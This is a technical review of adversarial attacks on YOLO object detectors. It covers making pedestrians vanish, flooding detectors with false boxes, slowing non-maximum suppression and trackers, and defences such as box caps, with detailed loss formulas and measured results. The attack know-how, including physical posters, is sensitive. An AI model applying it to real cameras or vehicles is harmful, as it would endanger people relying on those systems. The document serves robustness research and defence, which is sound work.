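Removing every detection is suspicious if the camera points at a busy street. To remove a single object, the attacker deletes only its box and label from the target output and keeps those of the other objects, as *On Feasibility of Intent Obfuscating Attacks* explains.

Suppose an image shows a person on a bicycle and the attacker wants to hide only the person. Boxes that detect the person count as background, so the attack lowers their objectness. The loss no longer reduces to objectness alone, because the bicycle keeps its assigned box, which still contributes objectness, coordinate and class terms. These terms discourage changes to the bicycle's detection.

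Under YOLOv3's training rule, a box that overlaps the bicycle by more than 0.5 adds no objectness loss, even if its label is "person". An attack that reuses the training code would therefore do nothing to suppress that box. Chow and colleagues leave this rule out of their loss formula, so whether this happens would depend on the implementation.

### TOG against YOLOv3

Chow and colleagues tested the attacks on PASCAL VOC, a collection of photographs with 20 object classes, using all 4,952 test images. They also used 5,000 images from COCO. The budget was 8/255, and each attack on an individual image took ten steps of about 2/255. These are the mAP scores before and after:

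| | VOC, Darknet-53 | VOC, MobileNetV1 | COCO, Darknet-53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 83.43 | 72.51 | 54.89 |
| Vanishing | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| Fabrication | 1.41 | 3.37 | 5.89 |
| Mislabelling, second-highest class | 4.58 | 3.75 | 7.02 |
| Mislabelling, lowest class | 1.73 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| Universal | 14.16 | 20.44 | 12.73 |

MobileNetV1 is a lighter backbone meant for small devices, and replacing Darknet-53 with it made little difference to the vanishing attack.

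An mAP of 0.31 means that YOLOv3 found almost nothing in the right place with the right label. The fall to 1.41 under the fabrication attack is harder to interpret. It suggests that the false boxes ranked above the correct ones, that the attack also damaged the real detections, or both.

The universal perturbation is weaker but much faster to apply. For the MobileNetV1 model, Chow and colleagues spent 8 hours computing it from 12,800 training images. Adding it to a new image then took 0.00136 seconds, compared with 0.37 seconds to compute a vanishing perturbation for that image. A camera running at 30 frames per second records 11 frames in that time, so the image-specific attack could not keep up with live video on their hardware.

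Chow and colleagues call the universal attack black-box because applying it requires no access to the detector. But they trained a separate perturbation for each detector using that detector's gradients, so the figures in the table are for a white-box attack that is fast to apply once the perturbation has been computed. An attacker who lacks the weights should expect the attack to be less effective.

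Later tests of TOG suggest that the near-zero scores are close to a best case for the attacker. Nguyen and colleagues got a 60% reduction from ten untargeted steps with a slightly larger budget, compared with 89% for fabrication in the original COCO test. A mismatch between implementations, which weakened TOG in the benchmark by Winter and colleagues, may partly explain the gap.

### Which part of the loss does the damage

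TOG's vanishing attack uses only objectness, so it doesn't show how much weaker an attack through the other loss terms would be. Choi and Tian (2022) made that comparison in *Adversarial Attack and Defense of YOLO Detectors in Autonomous Driving Scenarios*, using YOLOv4, which kept YOLOv3's objectness score. They raised one loss term at a time, with either a single FGSM step or ten PGD steps.

They used two sets of road images. KITTI has three classes (car, cyclist and pedestrian), and YOLOv4 scored 80.10 mAP on it before any attack. COCO_traffic is a subset of COCO with eight classes, where the clean score was 66.10. With a budget of 8/255, the attacks reduced mAP by this many points:

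| Term raised | KITTI, 1 step | KITTI, 10 steps | COCO_traffic, 1 step | COCO_traffic, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Localisation | 10.44 | 10.66 | 3.30 | 3.24 |
| Classification | 9.65 | 9.59 | 3.22 | 3.58 |
| Objectness | 27.31 | 55.83 | 12.45 | 47.08 |
| All three | 22.04 | 55.48 | 12.33 | 46.88 |

On KITTI, a ten-step attack using the objectness loss lowered detection accuracy about five times as much as one using the localisation loss. The abstract gives the advantage as 45.17%, but this is the difference in percentage points. The objectness attack also worked with a much smaller perturbation budget. At 2/255, it still lowered accuracy on KITTI by 42.64 points, while the localisation and classification attacks each lowered it by about 1 point.

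Adding the other two terms to objectness didn't help. With ten steps the combined loss did almost exactly as well as objectness alone, and with one step on KITTI it did 5 points worse. Each pixel can move in only one direction, and the three terms sometimes push it in different directions.

Choi and Tian suggest that objectness matters so much because both the box and the label depend on it. They also used t-SNE, a method for drawing high-dimensional data in two dimensions, to plot adversarial images made from each of the three terms. In their KITTI example, the objectness images lay between the localisation and classification groups and overlapped both, while those two groups didn't overlap each other. This is fairly weak evidence, since t-SNE doesn't preserve distances reliably.

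A simpler explanation is that the objectness loss also covers thousands of background boxes, so raising that loss mostly creates false objects. Choi and Tian saw many false positives under the objectness attack and far fewer under the other two attacks. Their objectness attack is closer to TOG's fabrication attack than to its vanishing attack, and the 55.83 points don't measure how many cars or pedestrians disappeared.

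Their results also don't show that class scores are hard to attack. TOG's mislabelling attack with the lowest-scoring class cut YOLOv3's mAP from 83.43 to 1.73, even though the boxes were supposed to stay in place. The experiments used different detectors, datasets and step sizes, and TOG lowered the whole loss towards a wrong label instead of raising only the class term. That last difference may matter a lot, because the boxes with the most certain labels contribute least to the gradient when an attacker raises the loss on a correct label, but most when the attacker lowers the loss towards a wrong one. Attacking objectness is an easy way to get a low mAP, but a better objective could probably make attacks on class scores much stronger than their results suggest.

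### Newer heads without an objectness score

In YOLOv8 and its successors, which have no objectness score, an attacker has to go through the class scores instead.

*Adversarial Robustness Analysis of Cloud-Assisted Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) gives YOLOv8's training loss as

L = λ₁ · L(CIoU) + λ₂ · L(BCE) + λ₃ · L(DFL)

The first and last terms, CIoU and DFL, train the boxes. CIoU measures how well a predicted box matches the real one in overlap, position and shape, and DFL trains the 16 bins that YOLOv8 uses for each side. BCE is the binary cross-entropy on the class scores. It has to cover background candidates too, because no other term trains their scores to be low.

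TOG's empty target works on this loss in much the same way. There are no real boxes to compare with, so the first and last terms disappear, and every class score now has a target of 0:

L = −λ₂ · Σᵢ Σ_c log(1 − pᵢ,c)

For a 640 by 640 image and 80 classes, the sum has 80 terms per box, or 672,000 in total, whereas YOLOv3's has one per box. Most are close to zero. A YOLOv8 box with a confidence of 0.84 has a top class logit of about 1.7, so lowering that logit by 1.7 brings the confidence to 0.5. The YOLOv3 box with the same confidence needed a drop of 1.9 in its objectness logit. Logits in different networks may respond differently to pixel changes, so the smaller drop doesn't show that YOLOv8 is less robust, but it gives no reason to expect YOLOv8 to be more robust either.

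Detectors without a separate objectness score can also be vulnerable to vanishing attacks. SSD, an older one-stage detector, has no such score, yet TOG's vanishing attack reduced the mAP of both SSD models that Chow and colleagues tested to below 10.

Experiments on YOLOv8 itself support the same conclusion. In *Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors*, Phuc, Vuong and colleagues attacked all five sizes of the model. At each step, their method reruns the detector and changes only the pixels inside the boxes the detector still reports, in the direction that raises the loss. It can stop when the detector reports no boxes. On COCO, with a confidence threshold of 0.5, clean mAP ranged from 25.04 for the smallest model to 40.02 for the largest. The attack reduced every model's mAP to 0.06 or less.

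These figures aren't comparable with TOG's because Phuc and colleagues set no limit on the change to each pixel and measured distortion as 1 minus the correlation between the attacked image and the original. Their attack also raises the whole loss, so it may change labels before the objects disappear. In one of their examples, the detector first reported the wrong objects, and after 90 iterations it reported none.

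Larger models required more distortion. In an example with a bear, the distortion was 0.04% for the smallest model and 5.6% for the largest. Perturbations made on the largest model also transferred well to the smallest, reducing its mAP from 25.04 to 1.42, while those made on the smallest left the largest at 29.52. The larger perturbations may account for much of this difference, since the attack has no fixed budget and keeps adding distortion until it succeeds.

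Overlapping objects were even harder to make disappear. The attack needed about 580 iterations on an image with an orange inside a person's bounding box, compared with 90 on the image without overlap. This is only one pair of images, but the result is consistent with the problem of competing candidates.

In *Investigating the Transferability of TOG Adversarial Attacks in YOLO Models*, Manasut, Ibtasham and colleagues (2025) compare YOLO versions more broadly, but they test TOG's fabrication attack, not vanishing. They trained two sizes each of YOLOv3, YOLOv5 and YOLOv8 on seven combinations of ship datasets, then used each of the 42 models to attack all 42 with a budget of 8/255. When the results are grouped by attacking model, the victims lost on average only about 9 to 11% of their original mAP. Nearly all of the 1,764 attacks were transfer attacks, and the white-box attacks were the strongest.

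Manasut and colleagues found no significant difference between architectures as sources of perturbations when the attacking and victim models shared no training data. When the models shared data, YOLOv5 and YOLOv8 were somewhat better sources than YOLOv3. These results suggest that the change of head does not make attacks much harder to build. They don't show which version resists attack best, because the statistical tests grouped the results by attacker, not by victim.

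*Fool the Stoplight* (2025) compares models more directly, testing patches on traffic-light detectors. YOLOv7, which still has an objectness score, was slightly more vulnerable than YOLOv8, which has none. The paper attributes YOLOv8's advantage to better data augmentation, optimisation and regularisation, not to the missing score. The patches mostly changed labels, such as red to green, and made lights vanish only on some datasets, so even a large difference between the models would be weak evidence about hiding objects.

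Removing the objectness score therefore hasn't removed the weakness. It is less clear whether it has reduced the weakness, because YOLOv8 changed the backbone, the training procedure and the head together. YOLOv3u would allow a cleaner test because it combines YOLOv3's backbone with YOLOv8's head. Running the vanishing attack on YOLOv3 and YOLOv3u, with the same training data and budget, would come much closer to isolating the effect of the score.

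The NMS-free heads learn to output one box per object, so an attacker may have only one strong candidate to remove. Sapkota and Karkee describe a design for the small YOLO27 models with two prediction scales instead of three, which could reduce the number of candidates further. These changes may make vanishing attacks easier, but a weak duplicate could also gain confidence when the main box loses it.

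### Which images are hard to attack

Some images need far more attack steps than others, even against the same detector. Xu and colleagues asked whether an attacker could predict this without running the attack. They fine-tuned YOLOv8s, the second-smallest YOLOv8 model, on two sets of street scenes, BDD100K and the harder EventPed, and tried to make the detector miss people.

Their score, called Quad-CLEVER, estimates how far the image has to move before a person's box falls below the threshold. Let s be the box's confidence and τ the threshold. The margin is g = log s − log τ, which is 0.52 for a confidence of 0.84 and a threshold of 0.5. The method then measures two properties of the network at the clean image: the slope b, which is how fast the margin shrinks in the steepest direction, and the curvature κ, which is how that slope changes along the way. The estimated distance is

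r = 2g / ( b + √(b² − 2κg) )

With a slope of 1 and no curvature, r is 0.52. If the curvature κ is 0.5, the slope flattens as the image changes, and r rises to 0.61. The calculation requires access to the model's weights, but it uses only one gradient and one second-derivative product per person, which is much less computation than an attack with hundreds of steps.

Xu and colleagues compared the score with the number of steps before the first success, up to a limit of 500. For PGD, the rank correlation was 0.975 on BDD100K and 0.922 on EventPed, where 1 would mean that the score and the step count ranked the images in the same order. For TOG, it was 0.607 and 0.701. Xu and colleagues attribute TOG's weaker correlation to interactions between candidates and to regeneration after NMS. The score follows only one box per person, so it cannot account for a runner-up box. On BDD100K, the correlation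 for TOG fell from 0.74 with one person in the scene to 0.50 with three, but on EventPed it rose slightly as the number of people increased.

How hard an image is to attack seems to depend partly on the image itself, not only on the attack. The hardest fifth of images for PGD and the hardest fifth for TOG overlapped by 71% on BDD100K and 80% on EventPed. The overlap expected by chance is about 20%.

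An attacker can use this to save computation. On BDD100K, giving more steps to images with high scores raised PGD's success rate by 3.08 percentage points over a fixed number of steps per image, with the same average number of steps. PGD also needed about 11 fewer steps per image to reach the same success rate. The saving was only about 2 steps for TOG on BDD100K and about 2 for both attacks on EventPed.

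The study is less informative about which people are hard to erase. Xu and colleagues define difficulty as the effort needed to suppress every pedestrian in an image, but their experiments count a success as soon as one person disappears, so an image's score is the lowest score of anyone in it. An image with one easily hidden pedestrian and two very robust ones counts as easy. The method does calculate a score for each person, but the correlations use only the lowest score in each image, so they don't show whether the method would correctly rank the people within a scene.

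## False detections and slowdown through non-maximum suppression

An attacker can also raise the confidence of boxes, as TOG's fabrication attack does to create false objects. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) then has to process thousands of newly confident boxes, and it deletes a box only if it overlaps a more confident box of the same class. If the boxes don't overlap, NMS keeps them all and the output fills with false detections. If they do overlap, NMS deletes most of them, but comparing them first takes time.

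### When confident boxes stop overlapping

With an IoU threshold of 0.5, NMS keeps only one of two 100 by 100 pixel boxes around the same object that are offset by 20 pixels along one axis. If both shrink to 20 by 20 pixels around their centres, they only touch at an edge. Their IoU is 0, so NMS keeps both, although neither fits the object any more.

They don't need to shrink that far. Two square boxes of width w, offset sideways by d pixels, have

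IoU = (w − d) / (w + d)

which equals 0.5 when w = 3d. With an offset of 20 pixels, both boxes survive at 60 by 60. YOLOv3 computes width and height exponentially, so the attacker only has to lower t_w and t_h by about 0.5 each. On the fine grid, where neighbouring centres are about 8 pixels apart, boxes in adjacent cells survive at 24 by 24 pixels or less.

Lowering the NMS threshold helps a little. At 0.3, the two boxes in the example would have to shrink to 37 pixels for both to survive. But no threshold removes boxes that don't overlap.

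### How Daedalus shrinks the boxes

Wang and colleagues built their attack, Daedalus, around this weakness. They wrote three candidate losses, and all three contain the term (sᵢ − 1)², where sᵢ is a box's confidence. Minimising it pushes boxes past the confidence threshold. The losses differ in how they reduce overlap. This is how they did on ten COCO images against YOLOv3:

| Loss | What it adds to the confidence term | Time per image | Images where the loss fell by 50% | By 70% | By 90% |
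|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | Average IoU with the other boxes of the class | 2,376 s | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| f₂ | Box area, plus a penalty for centres that are close together | 1,549 s | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| f₃ | Box area only | 1,337 s | 10 | 7 | 4 |

Both f₁ and f₂ include a term for every pair of boxes, which gets expensive with thousands of candidates. The cheapest loss, f₃, ignores pairs, because boxes that become small enough stop overlapping without anyone having to measure the overlap:

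f₃ = average over the attacked boxes of [ (sᵢ − 1)² + (wᵢhᵢ / WH)² ]

Here wᵢ and hᵢ are the box's width and height, and W and H are the image's. The attacker can include every class or only some, such as "person" and "car".

Wang and colleagues chose f₃ for its speed and success rate, but the success rates are not really comparable because success is judged by how far each loss falls from its own starting value. Success with f₃ probably depends more on confidence than on box size. In a 416 by 416 image, a 100 by 100 box adds only 0.003 to the area term, while a box with confidence near zero adds almost 1 to the confidence term.

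Daedalus minimises ‖δ‖ + c · f₃(x + δ) without a fixed distortion budget. It searches for a constant c that keeps the distortion low while cutting the loss by a chosen share γ. A larger γ means a stronger attack. The L2 version spreads the change over all pixels, and the L0 version changes only the pixels with the largest gradients.

### Thousands of boxes per image

On 100 clean COCO images, YOLOv3 output 812 boxes after NMS. On the attacked versions it output 286,469, or about 2,865 per image instead of 8. The false positive rate (the share of output boxes that match no real object) was at least 90% even at γ = 0.1 and reached 99.9% for strong attacks. Clean mAP was between 45 and 59, depending on the settings. Under attack it was at most 17.8, and it fell to 0 once γ exceeded 0.2.

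The mAP of 0 is a stronger result than the 99.9% false positive rate, which would be 99.7% even if YOLOv3 still found all eight real objects among 2,865 boxes. An mAP of 0 means that the correct boxes had disappeared or ranked so far below the false ones that they no longer counted. Both are plausible, since f₃ shrinks the boxes on real objects along with the rest.

Wang and colleagues describe the distortion as imperceptible, which seems right only for the weaker attacks. For the L2 version, they report an average distortion of 97 at γ = 0.3, 1,835 at 0.7 and 14,391 at 0.9. These are probably sums of squared changes on a 0-to-1 scale, because an ordinary L2 distance could not exceed about 720 for an image of this size. If so, the typical change per pixel value is 3 or 4 steps out of 255 at γ = 0.3, 15 steps at 0.7 and 42 steps at 0.9. The weakest of these attacks reduces mAP to 0, so an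 attacker who only wants to ruin the output has little reason to use a stronger one.

Soft-NMS lowers the confidence of overlapping boxes instead of deleting them. It doesn't help because, like ordinary NMS, it leaves boxes without overlap alone. When Wang and colleagues tried two versions of it on one image, the false positive rate was 100% at most attack strengths.

Another defense deleted boxes smaller than 10^3.62, which is about 65 by 65 pixels if the limit refers to area. This barely changed the false positive rate or mAP. In an image with 2,865 boxes, a filter could remove 95% of them and more than nine in ten of the rest would still be false. The filter would also hurt detection on clean images, since five of YOLOv3's nine anchors are smaller than the limit. Passing the image through an autoencoder trained to remove perturbations worked slightly better, but more than 60% of the reported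 boxes were still false.

### Other detectors and printed posters

Daedalus perturbations transfer poorly between detectors with different backbones. Wang and colleagues addressed this by averaging the loss over YOLOv3, SSD and RetinaNet, and they show images that break NMS in all three. Of the GitHub projects they surveyed, 54.9% used one of these models. That is an upper estimate of how many projects such an image would affect, because it assumes that they all kept the public weights, and the paper gives no success rate for the combined attack.

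They also printed the perturbation as a poster. To keep it effective when filmed, they optimised it over frames from a video of the scene, applying random zoom and rotation and penalising colours that a printer can't reproduce. The largest poster worked from 0.2 to 1.8 metres away and up to 19.5 degrees to either side, while the smallest worked only up to 1.2 metres. That is enough for the setting they tested, an automated stockroom where people hold items up to a camera, but would be of little use on a road.

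### The cost of comparing boxes

The slowest case for greedy NMS is the one Daedalus aims for, in which no box overlaps another and NMS deletes nothing. With n boxes of one class, the first round makes n − 1 comparisons, the next makes n − 2, and so on:

(n − 1) + (n − 2) + … + 1 = n(n − 1) / 2

| Boxes entering NMS | Comparisons at most |
|---|---|
| 80 (a typical clean driving image) | 3,160 |
| 8,400 (all YOLOv8 candidates at 640 by 640) | 35.3 million |
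| 10,647 (all YOLOv3 candidates at 416 by 416) | 56.7 million |
| 25,200 (all YOLOv5 candidates at 640 by 640) | 317.5 million |

In the worst case, each round of non-maximum suppression leaves one box fewer than the last, and the total number of comparisons grows quadratically because the comparisons from each round are added together. *Phantom Sponges* mistakenly gives this worst case as factorial, O(n!), which would require multiplying them. For 20 boxes, the quadratic formula gives 190 comparisons, while 20! is about 2.4 quintillion. The mistake doesn't affect the paper's experiments, which measured real running times.

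### Phantom Sponges: adding boxes and keeping the real ones

Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues, who designed the attack, wanted to slow a detector down without making it obviously fail. Their attack is a universal perturbation, and its loss has three terms:

- **Confidence.** Every candidate below the confidence threshold T adds its shortfall, T − s. A box that has passed the threshold adds nothing.
- **Box area.** The average area of the boxes that reach NMS, so that fewer of them overlap and NMS needs more rounds.
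- **IoU.** For each object detected in the clean image, 1 minus the best IoU with any detection in the attacked image. This keeps the real detections in place.

The weights λ₁ for confidence and λ₃ for IoU add up to 1, so the attacker has to trade one against the other. Shapira and colleagues trained perturbations on 1,500 driving images with "car" as the target class and tested them on 500 others. These are the results for YOLOv5s, a small YOLOv5 model:

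| Perturbation | Boxes entering NMS | NMS time | Original objects still detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 2.2 ms | 100% |
| ε = 30, λ₁ = 0.6 | 9,000 | 13 ms | 77% |
| ε = 70, λ₁ = 0.8 | 16,000 | 25.8 ms | 45% |
| ε = 70, λ₁ = 1 | 19,200 | 37.1 ms | 18% |

Here ε limits the L2 norm of the whole perturbation. An ε of 30 spread evenly over a 640 by 640 image would change each pixel value by about 7 out of 255, and an ε of 70 would change it by about 16. Random noise of the same size didn't slow NMS.

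It is hard for the attack to slow the detector much without being noticed, because the detector also misses real objects. Even the mildest setting in the table loses nearly a quarter of them, and the strongest loses most. In a test on 15 video clips, the strongest setting raised the time per frame from 24.7 to 62.2 ms, which cut the frame rate from about 40 to 16 frames per second. The paper reports this as a 251% increase in time, but the new time is about 2.5 times the original, an increase of about 152%.

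The IoU term pushes the false boxes to places where real objects are rare. In driving images these are the edges of the frame, so one perturbation works for most images. The photographs in PASCAL VOC have no such regular layout, and on that dataset the mildest setting got only 3,000 boxes into NMS and kept 72% of the objects.

The confidence term probably also explains why Phantom Sponges lowered mAP so little in the benchmark by Winter and colleagues. Once a false box passes the confidence threshold, raising its score further doesn't improve the attack's objective, so most false boxes should score just above the threshold and rank below the real objects, where they don't lower AP.

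Transfer between versions was poor. A perturbation trained on YOLOv5s alone sent only 10 boxes into NMS on YOLOv3 and 5 on YOLOv4, fewer than a clean image would. It also left YOLOv3 with 10% of the original detections, so it hid objects instead of adding them. A perturbation trained on all three versions worked on all three, sending between 11,800 and 14,500 boxes into NMS. Shapira and colleagues conclude that an attacker doesn't need to know which version the victim runs, but that holds only if the victim's version was used in training. In the *Phantom Sponges* supplement, a perturbation trained on YOLOv5s and YOLOv4 did not slow YOLOv3.

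### Overload: only the number of boxes matters

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Overload*, asked whether a latency attack needs to shrink boxes or separate them at all. Common GPU implementations compute the IoU of every pair before they delete anything, so overlapping boxes cost nearly as much as separate ones. If C is the number of boxes entering NMS and B the number that survive, they model the time as

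T ≈ s · (C² + B · C)

where s depends on the hardware. If almost nothing survives, the time is about sC². If everything survives, it is 2sC². Shrinking the boxes can therefore at most double the time, while sending in more boxes raised it up to 20 times in their measurements. When C is small, fixed overheads dominate and the time hardly changes.

They checked this by running the same attack on YOLOv5s with different NMS thresholds. These are the median images by running time:

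| NMS threshold | Boxes entering | Boxes surviving | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20,579 | 550 | 200.0 ms |
| 0.45 | 24,000 | 2,250 | 217.8 ms |
| 0.80 | 24,345 | 12,504 | 234.7 ms |
| 1 | 24,381 | 24,381 | 245.4 ms |

The number of surviving boxes rises 44-fold, while the time rises by less than a quarter. The results for YOLOv5n, an even smaller model, are less consistent. Its median time was 52 ms at a threshold of 0, 129 ms at 0.45 and 61 ms at 0.80, so the formula is only a rough guide for this model. The top row is also relevant to Daedalus, because hundreds of false detections remain even when NMS deletes every box that overlaps a more confident one by any amount.

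Overload therefore drops the area and IoU terms and only raises confidence. It also adds what Chen and colleagues call spatial attention, which divides the image into a grid and puts less effort into cells that already hold plenty of boxes or that won't produce more. The simpler loss is much faster to optimise. Overload processed 16 images in about 3 minutes, while Daedalus took about 145 minutes for 10.

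Chen and colleagues tested 1,000 COCO images on an Nvidia Jetson NX, a small computer for cameras and robots. The median time for YOLOv5s rose from 16.4 to 217.8 ms. When they fed the images through a complete pipeline, the frame rate fell from 43.5 to 4.3 per second, and it fell to 12.3 when only a quarter of the images were adversarial. Faster hardware suffered less:

| Hardware | Clean images | Attacked images |
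|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 16 ms | 54 ms |
| Nvidia A10 | 14 ms | 52 ms |
| Nvidia 1080 Ti | 11 ms | 62 ms |
| Nvidia Jetson NX | 23 ms | 230 ms |

Computing power may be only part of the reason. *Can't Slow me Down* (2024) attributes some of the delay to moving data between processors in every round of NMS, which computes overlaps on the GPU and deletes boxes on the CPU.

Overload sent about 20,000 boxes into NMS and kept 44% of the original detections, yet mAP fell below 0.001. This fits the explanation for Phantom Sponges' mild effect on mAP. Overload keeps raising a box's objectness after it passes the threshold, so its false boxes can outrank the real ones. The two attacks are otherwise hard to compare, because Overload computes a new perturbation for each image.

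### Would the delay matter in practice?

Later attacks show the same trade-off between delay and stealth. The survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes Groundswell, which places its false boxes where they interfere least with real objects. Its strongest form raised YOLOv5s's processing time from 15.2 to 41.4 ms but preserved only 18% of the real detections. A weaker form preserved 64% and raised the time to 24.0 ms.

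Other attacks reach the detector in different ways. In *Investigating Physical Latency Attacks against Camera-based Perception*, Muller, Song and colleagues used a projector to create false objects in the scene, and the survey reports delays of up to 8.1 seconds. The attack in *Bit Flip Induced Latency Attacks in Object Detection* (2025) alters stored model parameters rather than the image. Flipping 31 bits increased latency by up to 71.6 ms.

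The most sceptical assessment is *Latency NMS Attacks*, by Monteuuis and colleagues, who tested Daedalus, Phantom Sponges, Overload and a variant of Phantom Sponges under more realistic conditions, using 15 YOLO models, seven hardware platforms and several export formats. The attacks didn't transfer between YOLO versions or even between sizes of one version. The universal perturbations stopped working on images from a different dataset, even when it was another set of driving images. They conclude that NMS latency attacks in their current form are "just fantasy".

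The evidence that these attacks transfer poorly between models is convincing and agrees with Shapira and colleagues' own findings, so an attacker would need to know the exact model. The conclusion about delay is weaker. According to Gu, Gao and colleagues, Monteuuis and colleagues timed non-maximum suppression (NMS) on each platform with artificial sets of boxes, then asked whether any attack could produce enough boxes to exceed a limit of 100 to 500 ms. No attack could when NMS ran on a GPU. When it ran on a CPU, attacks on YOLOv5 could reach 2 seconds, while attacks on YOLOv8 stayed below 500 ms because that model produces a third as many candidates.

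The harm from a latency attack depends largely on the deadline. Overload's 54 ms on an A100 is well within a limit of 100 ms, but exceeds the 33 ms per frame available to a system that has to process 30 frames per second. The Jetson's 230 ms would miss both limits. A latency attack is probably a real problem for a cheap device that runs a known, older model, and much less of one for a car with a fast GPU and a current detector.

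### What caps on the number of boxes give up

Since the running time of NMS depends on the number of boxes, an obvious defence is to limit that number. Gu, Gao and colleagues distinguish between capping the boxes that enter NMS and capping those that leave it, because only an input cap reliably limits the computation. Ultralytics' software has both, with defaults of 30,000 boxes in and 300 out. At the usual image size, the default input cap never takes effect, because YOLOv5 produces only 25,200 candidates and YOLOv8 only 8,400.

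Monteuuis and colleagues reported success with the exit cap. Lowering it from 300 to 10 reduced the number of reported boxes under attack from 152–300 to 6–8, close to the 5 or 6 on clean images. But a cap of 10 guarantees at most 10 boxes, and the software applies it after NMS has finished, so the result doesn't show that NMS ran any faster. Monteuuis and colleagues chose that value to suit COCO photographs, and in heavy traffic it would discard real cars and pedestrians.

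The standard NMS implementation that Ultralytics uses applies its exit cap only after it has finished processing the boxes, so the cap does not save time in NMS. If NMS instead stopped as soon as it had kept 300 of 25,200 boxes, it would need at most about 7.6 million comparisons instead of 317.5 million.

A tighter cap on the number of boxes entering NMS would directly limit the slowdown. With at most 1,000 boxes, NMS never makes more than 499,500 comparisons, and a typical driving image passes it only about 80 boxes, so the cap would rarely matter without an attack. Software normally keeps the most confident boxes. Under Phantom Sponges, that should favour the real objects, because the false boxes sit near the confidence threshold. Under Overload, the false boxes may be more confident than the real ones and crowd them out, leaving the detector fast again but still wrong. Shapira et al.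 and Chen et al. both warn that a cap can make the detector miss real objects.

A time limit has a similar drawback. Ultralytics' software can abandon the remaining images in a batch when NMS takes too long. Those images then get no detections rather than late ones, and either result would serve an attacker who wants to disable a camera.

### Detectors without NMS

NMS-free detectors run the same computation on every image, however many objects it contains. Besides YOLOv10 and YOLO26, they include DETR-type transformer detectors, which output a fixed number of predictions, often 300. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their Overload attack doesn't apply directly to NMS-free models.

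In *TrackFlood*, Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026) tested whether detectors that run without non-maximum suppression are safe from these attacks. They attacked the smallest YOLOv10 and YOLO26 models and RT-DETR-l, a real-time transformer detector, on video from KITTI. On a Jetson AGX Orin, the detectors' running time stayed within 1% of normal at every perturbation budget, but they still reported false objects. In one frame, a perturbation of 8/255 computed for that frame alone raised the number of YOLO26 detections from 7 to 40.

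These false detections slow down the next stage, the tracker, which links detections across frames so that each object keeps one identity. With D detections and T existing tracks, a typical tracker scores D × T possible matches and then searches for the best overall assignment. TrackFlood's loss has one term for the number of boxes above the threshold and another that rewards distance between boxes. Scattered boxes each start their own track, while boxes that lie close together may end up in a single one, so the distance term serves to create more tracks rather than to evade a filter.

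Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues trained a universal perturbation of 8/255 for each detector and tested it on 593 new frames with ByteTrack, a common tracker:

| | YOLO26 | YOLOv10 | RT-DETR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detections per frame, clean | 6.0 | 5.9 | 22.8 |
| Detections per frame, attacked | 9.1 | 14.2 | 65.4 |
| Tracker time, clean | 2.35 ms | 2.26 ms | 3.06 ms |
| Tracker time, attacked | 2.93 ms | 3.60 ms | 6.80 ms |
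| Total time, relative to clean | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1.22 |

These delays are small, and no frame missed its 33 ms deadline in the ByteTrack tests at this budget. The figures also vary between runs. A second RT-DETR perturbation trained at the same budget produced 36.8 detections per frame instead of 65.4. Serious delays appeared only at a budget of 32/255, where YOLOv10 produced 238 detections per frame. With ByteTrack, the total time was 6.9 times normal and 62% of frames missed the deadline. With OC-SORT, a slower tracker, the total time was 13.5 times normal and every frame missed the deadline.

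Removing NMS eliminates the delay inside the detector but not the false detections, which become easier to produce in one respect. Daedalus has to shrink boxes so that NMS won't delete them, but an NMS-free head outputs duplicates at full size if their scores are high enough. The main protection in these models is a limit on how many boxes they can report. YOLO26's NMS-free head reports at most 300, about a tenth of the number Daedalus produced with YOLOv3.

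Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues counted detections but didn't report mAP, so we can't tell from their results whether the correct boxes survived among the false ones. They also assumed the attacker had full access to the model's weights.

*Real-Time Source-Free Object Detection* (2026) notes that several DETR variants also have the second, denser head that YOLOv10 and YOLO26 keep. In YOLO26 that head needs NMS, so the detector is still vulnerable to attacks on NMS when a user runs it.

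Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues also tried a cap between the detector and the tracker, which admits only the K most confident detections per frame. Against the universal attack at 8/255, it had to be tight enough to discard real detections before it helped much:

| Detector and cap | Clean detections admitted | Total time under attack, relative to clean |
|---|---|---|
| RT-DETR, no cap | 100% | 1.08 |
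| RT-DETR, K = 40 | 97% | 1.07 |
| RT-DETR, K = 10 | 42% | 1.01 |
| YOLO26, no cap | 100% | 1.17 |
| YOLO26, K = 10 | 95% | 1.10 |
| YOLO26, K = 5 | 67% | 1.03 |

Losing more than half of all detections to avoid an 8% delay is a bad tradeoff. The cap makes more sense against a stronger attack, where a looser limit would already exclude most of the false boxes, but the tests didn't cover that case. The cap also limits only how many boxes enter the tracker in each frame. The trackers in these tests keep an unmatched track for 30 frames, so even with K = 10 an attacker could build up about 300 false tracks.

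## Shifted boxes and wrong labels

An attack can make detections wrong without changing their number, by moving or resizing a box or changing its label. Researchers have paid less attention to misplaced boxes than to the other errors. Nguyen and colleagues sort attack outcomes into five categories (vanishing, fabrication, wrong labels, delay and random output), none of which is specific to misplaced boxes. They also list the parts of the detector targeted by each of 23 attacks. Several of these attacks change box coordinates, but all of those also target a confidence or objectness score.

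### How far one box can move

A 100 by 100 pixel box that shifts sideways by 34 pixels has an IoU of 66/134, or 0.49, with its old position. If it fitted the object exactly before the shift, it now counts as a miss at the usual threshold of 0.5.

On YOLOv3's coarse grid, a single box can't move that far sideways. The sigmoid keeps its centre inside a cell 32 pixels wide, and even a move from one edge of the cell to the other leaves an IoU of 0.52. Since a miss takes a shift of more than a third of the box's width, each grid has a limit on the boxes that can miss in this way:

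| Grid | Longest move, edge to edge | Can miss if narrower than | Longest move from the middle | Can miss if narrower than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 × 13 | 32 px | 96 px | 16 px | 48 px |
| 26 × 26 | 16 px | 48 px | 8 px | 24 px |
| 52 × 52 | 8 px | 24 px | 4 px | 12 px |

Of the nine anchors at their preset sizes, only the smallest (10 by 13) can miss by moving sideways from the middle of its cell. Diagonal moves lower the IoU more. The 100 by 100 box drops to an IoU of 0.30 if it moves from one corner of a coarse cell to the opposite one, but only to 0.55 if it moves from the middle to a corner.

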